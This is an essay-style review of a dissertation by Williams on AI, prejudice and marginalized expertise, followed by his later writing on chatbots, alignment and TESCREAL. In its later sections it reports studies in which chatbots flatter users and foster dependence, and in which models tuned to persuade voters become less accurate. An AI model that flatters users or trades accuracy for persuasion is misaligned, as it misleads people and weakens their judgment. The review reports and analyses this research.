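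But people who compare experiences can also confirm one another's mistakes. Williams concedes in the foreword that the same cycle of expectation and confirmation produces science, prejudice and conspiracy theories. He says the difference is whether people can recognize and adjust the cycle. That standard is sound, but it has to apply to marginalized groups as well as to professions, which will sometimes mean checking sincere testimony against other evidence.

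### The recommendations

Williams's main recommendation in Chapter 5 is to give marginalized experts authority. Companies can ignore an internal ethics board and fire its members, so he would place these experts among senior executives, where they could advise the board of directors directly, and on government commissions up to cabinet level. They would work alongside people with technical training, and some would have that training themselves.

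Williams contrasts this with using people as data. NASA tested eleven deaf men from what is now Gallaudet University to learn how weightlessness affects the body, but when he wrote, no Deaf person had become an astronaut. His examples of people with real authority are Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House science office, and Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Trump dismissed Bedoya in March 2025, so such authority can end when the government changes.

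Williams also wants companies to disclose how their algorithms work, make them understandable to the public and answer for the harm they do. Disclosure alone achieves little if nobody can force a change.

Williams looks to outside regulators for that. In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and destroy the algorithms it had built with it. Williams also mentions new Chinese rules that require apps to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations, and suggests that some platforms have done so much harm that governments should break them up.

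Williams's most far-reaching proposal is a right of refusal. In Chapter 3 he asks developers to "accept the determinations of these groups when they oppose and resist technological development". He is thinking of surveillance, including facial recognition, as well as policing and killing at a distance. He welcomes the United Nations human rights office's 2021 call for a moratorium on AI that seriously endangers human rights, but wishes it had explicitly named racism, ableism and other prejudices. He also allows that there may be no just way to have AI. In that case, he argues, people should get rid of it, and those it harmed most should control whatever replaces it.

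The remaining proposals concern culture and education. Engineers would study disability, society and philosophy from the start, taught by people trained in those subjects, instead of learning ethics as "how to not get sued". Universities would treat Indigenous and religious traditions as sources of knowledge. Companies would change their datasets, design teams, funding and research questions. The public would take part through activism and citizen science councils.

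Williams argues that developers could have foreseen much of the harm if the right people had been in charge. They could have known that hiring software would shut out disabled, female and Black applicants, because research and the applicants' own experience had shown that human recruiters did the same. The example is good evidence that companies ignored a warning, and a reason to give power to people who would have insisted on heeding it. It is weaker evidence that only lived experience could have supplied the warning, since any company could have read the research.

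### Who speaks for a group?

Someone has to exercise a right of refusal, and people within a group disagree. Williams opposes choosing one prominent person to represent everyone and wants the people most affected to decide. Near the end of the dissertation, he draws on the educator Paulo Freire to say that some oppressed people take on their oppressors' outlook and may welcome predictive policing even if they know the harm it can do. Others may not want to take part at all. He hopes to build systems that would not harm these people either.

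This reply treats support for a technology as a symptom. But a Black shopkeeper who wants cameras after three robberies draws on lived experience, and so does the neighbor whom police stop every week. Williams cannot credit one and explain away the other without a reason that doesn't depend on which conclusion he prefers. The voting rule matters too. If any member can veto a technology, the neighbor can overrule the shopkeeper. If the majority decides, people who belong to several marginalized groups may usually be outvoted because there are few of them, a problem intersectionality was meant to prevent.

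Groups can also conflict, as two of Williams's examples suggest. He places abortion after prenatal screening for Down syndrome in the history of eugenics. He also cites *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, as a case of the law taking protections away. A person can consistently oppose pressure to abort and defend the right to choose. But suppose a company develops AI that makes the screening more accurate, and disabled people's organizations reject it while many pregnant women want it. Williams would give authority to both groups, and each can claim to be the most affected.

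Williams comes closest to describing a procedure in Chapter 4, in his account of safe spaces, where members agree on the terms together and keep checking that the terms still work. That suits a small group whose members can leave, but a regulator's decision binds people who never agreed to anything. Williams says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer", only needs and power relations that shift from case to case. A public council could work on that basis if it had rules for choosing its members, taking votes and hearing appeals, but he does not propose any.

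## How does Williams's later public writing draw on the dissertation?

After 2022 Williams wrote more for general readers. He kept the dissertation's account of how prejudice gets into software and its demand that marginalized people lead the work, but mostly dropped religion and magic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he turned to a newer worry, that chatbots would damage people's shared ability to work out what is true.

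One early blog post discussed the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, principles that the White House published in October 2022. Williams counted 16 uses of "law enforcement" in it, 14 of them about why police might have to set the principles aside. Ten of the 11 uses of "national security" were also about such exceptions. The count reflects how much the drafters thought about exceptions, but it doesn't measure how widely agencies would use them. Still, police and the military are the users Williams worries about most, and a right of refusal does little to protect people from them if they can ignore it.

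### Two articles for a general audience

*Bias Optimizers* (2023), an article in the magazine *American Scientist*, makes the dissertation's argument about data but leaves out nearly all of its discussion of religion. The main exception is a remark that companies sell algorithms as magical, although a recipe for pumpkin pie is an algorithm too. Williams again distinguishes bias from prejudice, and reuses the examples of cameras that misread Asian faces and software that sets disability benefits.

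The new material is about chatbots. A chatbot learns from a huge body of text which words tend to go together, and produces the reply a user is statistically likely to accept. If the text links doctors with men, the reply will too, and a user who already shares that assumption will take it as confirmation. Williams calls the result a "confirmation bias optimizer".

Williams had tested this on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When asked who was late in "The doctor yelled at the nurse because he was late", Bard answered that it was the doctor. When the sentence was "The doctor apologized to the nurse because she was late", Bard answered that it was the nurse. It makes more sense for the nurse to be late in the first sentence and the doctor in the second, so Bard seems to have relied on the gender stereotype over the meaning. Two replies from one chatbot are too few to measure anything, but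 the test is clever.

Errors can also compound. Williams imagines a hospital that combines a program able to tell a patient's ethnicity from X-rays with another that misdiagnoses kidney disease in Black patients. A chatbot then explains the diagnosis to the patient, and the doctor receives the combined result as a recommendation. An audit of any one program could miss the errors they produce together.

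In the dissertation, people bracket by taking their own expectations into account. In his later public writing, Williams proposes building bracketing into a system that keeps rechecking its associations and looks for alternatives. He admits that this would be hard, since most people are bad at bracketing. Someone would also have to decide which associations to distrust, and he wants marginalized people to do that as "design leaders" rather than test subjects. He also wants companies to ask permission before using anyone's data, and regulators to make them state that chatbots are not truth-telling machines. He does not repeat the dissertation's call for developers to accept a group's refusal.

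In the article, Williams repeats the mistaken claim that early word embeddings got their prejudices from the Enron emails. The magazine's summary also says that chatbots cannot independently seek out information that contradicts their built-in assumptions, which is out of date because many can now search the web.

In August 2023 Williams wrote for *WIRED* about Zoom changing its terms of service so that it could train AI on customers' data. Hodge (2023), in *Not so private room*, quoted his line that "coerced consent is no consent at all". She explained that the coercion arose because the account owner chose whether to share a meeting's data and everyone else had to accept that or leave, which gives people little choice when the host is their employer or doctor.

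The dissertation makes the same point about consent by calling magic a curse when it binds people against their will. The Zoom article makes it by discussing only a contract. When Zoom backed down, Williams complained that the company had withdrawn instead of offering people meaningful control. The outcome satisfied anyone who only wanted Zoom to leave their meetings alone, but Williams wanted users to have a say in the terms.

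### Magic, for readers of religion

Williams kept the dissertation's religious argument for readers already interested in religion. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…*, published in the journal *American Religion* in 2023, shares its title with a section of Chapter 1 and, according to a note, is adapted from the dissertation. In it, Williams adds angels to the dissertation's discussion of djinn. He suggests that early AI researchers wanted messengers of pure reason, without bodies or feelings, and may have got something closer to djinn.

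He also distinguishes the secrecy of AI companies, which hide how their systems work to escape responsibility, from that of people with persecuted beliefs, who have kept quiet to avoid torture or death. This complicates the dissertation's main recommendation that developers learn from marginalized people's experience, because some of those people may have good reasons not to share it.

The article leaves out COMPAS and the measured error rates of facial recognition, so it adds no evidence that old stories lead engineers to choose one design over another.

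### Does AI already have human values?

*On Truth, Values, Knowledge, and Democracy in the Age of Generative "AI"*, Williams's keynote at an ethics conference in October 2024, starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In that account, a liar has to know the truth, or think they know it, to lead someone away from it, while a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true.

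Williams classes chatbots as bullshitters because they produce whatever answer the user is likely to accept, true or not. On this view, a "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented fact, comes from the same process as a correct answer, so engineers can reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them. He fears that chatbots could damage the shared checking of experience that the dissertation calls intersubjectivity, because people can mistake a fluent answer with nobody's experience behind it for another person's testimony.

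Researchers usually describe the alignment problem as getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend or the values people hold, and they worry that a capable system will pursue something else. Williams replies that AI is already aligned with human values, and that these are in very large part "woefully under-examined" and "terrible".

The argument depends on where an AI system's values come from. Chatbots learn from what people have written, human raters then reward the answers they prefer, and companies decide what to build and sell. If many employers have looked down on disabled applicants, hiring software that rejects those applicants accurately reflects its sources, and matching employers' values more closely would make it worse. "Human values" is therefore not a safe target until someone has decided which values to use and whose they should be.

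Many alignment researchers would accept most of this. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to give a system values, and a normative part, which values to give it. He looks for principles that people who disagree about morality could still endorse as fair. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By that definition, software that tries to do what a bigot wants is aligned, and someone who accepts the definition can still agree that the software does harm.

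The best reply to Williams is that settling the normative part of the problem would leave the technical part unsolved, as one of his own examples shows. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, Williams (2026) recalls asking Bard for ten wild mushrooms to forage, with recipes. Some of its answers described toxic species as edible and included tasting notes. Nobody at Google wanted to poison its customers. Williams could say that Google valued speed over care, which might explain why it released Bard when it did, but engineers would still need to work out how to build a chatbot that gets the mushrooms right.

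His proposed reforms need the technical part too. Even if marginalized experts controlled a company and agreed on an excellent set of values, they would still need a way to make the system act on those values and to check that it did, which is the problem the djinn story describes.

Williams's challenge still applies to anyone who works only on the technical part. If alignment means doing what the operator wants, progress on it gives employers and police more obedient tools. His word "under-examined" is less fair to the developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their models should behave. But the companies chose who did the examining, which is what Williams objects to in the dissertation.

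### *Failures of "AI" Promise*

In *Failures of "AI" Promise* (2025), a December blog post, Williams argues that chatbots mislead voters, weaken critical thinking, make people less willing to help one another, and use alarming amounts of water and energy. He wants institutions to deal with these problems before they bring AI into schools and workplaces. This is milder than the dissertation's right of refusal, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the technology. The post does not discuss religion.

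The text does not name the studies it draws on, though some are easy to identify. Williams reports that the more persuasive chatbots are with voters, the less they stick to the facts. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiments measured changes in opinion, not votes, and the result suggests that much depends on what developers train a model to do.

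In the 2026 chapter, Williams names three papers to support the claim about critical thinking. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed office workers, who reported making less mental effort, so the evidence is self-reported. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those who had practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it than students who never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

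In April 2025, Williams objected to OpenAI's offer of free student access to ChatGPT's paid version during final exams, and he had good grounds to do so. The broader claim that relying on AI harms critical thinking should specify how people are using it.

Williams also writes that users prefer flattering chatbots and become more hostile to other people, who flatter them less. This claim resembles the findings of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues. Participants who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair a quarrel and more sure that they were right, but they trusted the chatbot more. Williams's claim that users become more hostile goes further than these findings, because the researchers asked participants what they intended to do.

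The International Energy Agency's forecast supports Williams on energy. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency expected data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024, with AI as the main cause of the growth.

The claim that chatbot output is "always bullshit", even when it is right, has aged worst. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. The firm has found wide differences between models.

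A model could score zero by refusing every question, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is well informed. But the differences show that some chatbots are more prone to guessing than others. Developers can make a model much more likely to decline to answer when it would be wrong. This is compatible with Williams's narrower point that engineers cannot eliminate hallucinations.

Developers also train models to give correct answers, not only answers people will accept. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems.

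### *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*

Williams's 2026 chapter for a book on the political theorist Langdon Winner brings together most of this material. Winner argued in 1980 that artifacts have politics, and his best-known example is Robert Moses's low bridges over New York's parkways. Buses could not pass under them, which made it harder for poor, Black and Puerto Rican residents to reach the beach. Williams reports the objections that buses had other routes and that Moses may not have intended the effect, and answers that people build their values into things whether they mean to or not.

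Williams is less careful with Facebook, whose harm to girls' mental health he traces to Facemash, a site for rating women's looks. He says Mark Zuckerberg made Facemash with the Winklevoss twins, but they were not involved. A larger problem is that an ugly origin does not prove present harm, which is also a problem for the dissertation's discussion of eugenics.

The chapter has more direct evidence on lending. Researchers gave chatbots more than 6,000 sample loan applications based on 2022 mortgage data. The chatbots recommended denial more often for Black applicants than for statistically identical white applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, they approved 95% of white applicants and less than 80% of Black applicants. Because the applications matched, this comparison avoids the problem with COMPAS, where the two groups had different rearrest rates.

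Williams returns to religion for about a paragraph. The Israeli military calls one of its targeting systems "the Gospel", and Williams argues that such a name makes people treat the output as infallible. This is a smaller and better claim than the dissertation's about djinn. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same recommendations under different names.

The chapter also repeats the talk's claim that AI is aligned with human values, many of them terrible. Williams lists racism, ableism and eugenics among them, along with efficiency and speed, which many people would defend.

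### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In June 2023, Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the *Financial Times* had used or looked into the word, and that the investor Marc Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Williams cites Gebru's work and shares her suspicion of transhumanism, but does not use the label in the two 2023 articles, the slides for the 2024 talk or the 2025 essay.

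Gebru and Torres argue, as Torres summarizes it in *TESCREAL*, that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of a movement that began in the early 1990s and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Williams focuses on the belief that there is one right kind of mind or body, which he finds in IQ tests and benefits software as well as in dreams of uploading. A benefits official can hold this belief without having heard of the Singularity. Williams's account explains more of the harm that AI does now, while Gebru and Torres's better explains why particular companies exist, and historians could check theirs against who founded and funded those companies.

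Many of the people the TESCREAL label describes dislike it (Longterm Wiki, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (*Asterisk*, 2024) objects that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement. The objection has some merit, since an effective altruist can give to malaria charities without supporting mind uploading. Williams mostly avoids it by criticizing transhumanism and the Singularity directly.

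### Who has discussed the dissertation?

Few people besides Williams seem to have discussed the dissertation in print. He cites it in the *American Religion* article and the 2026 chapter, and has reprinted its imagined dialogue between Descartes, Kurzweil, "Tech Bros" and others on his blog. Hodge quoted the Zoom article, not the dissertation. The dissertation's ideas have reached the public mainly through Williams's own shorter pieces, and its argument about religion, the most unusual part, has spread least.
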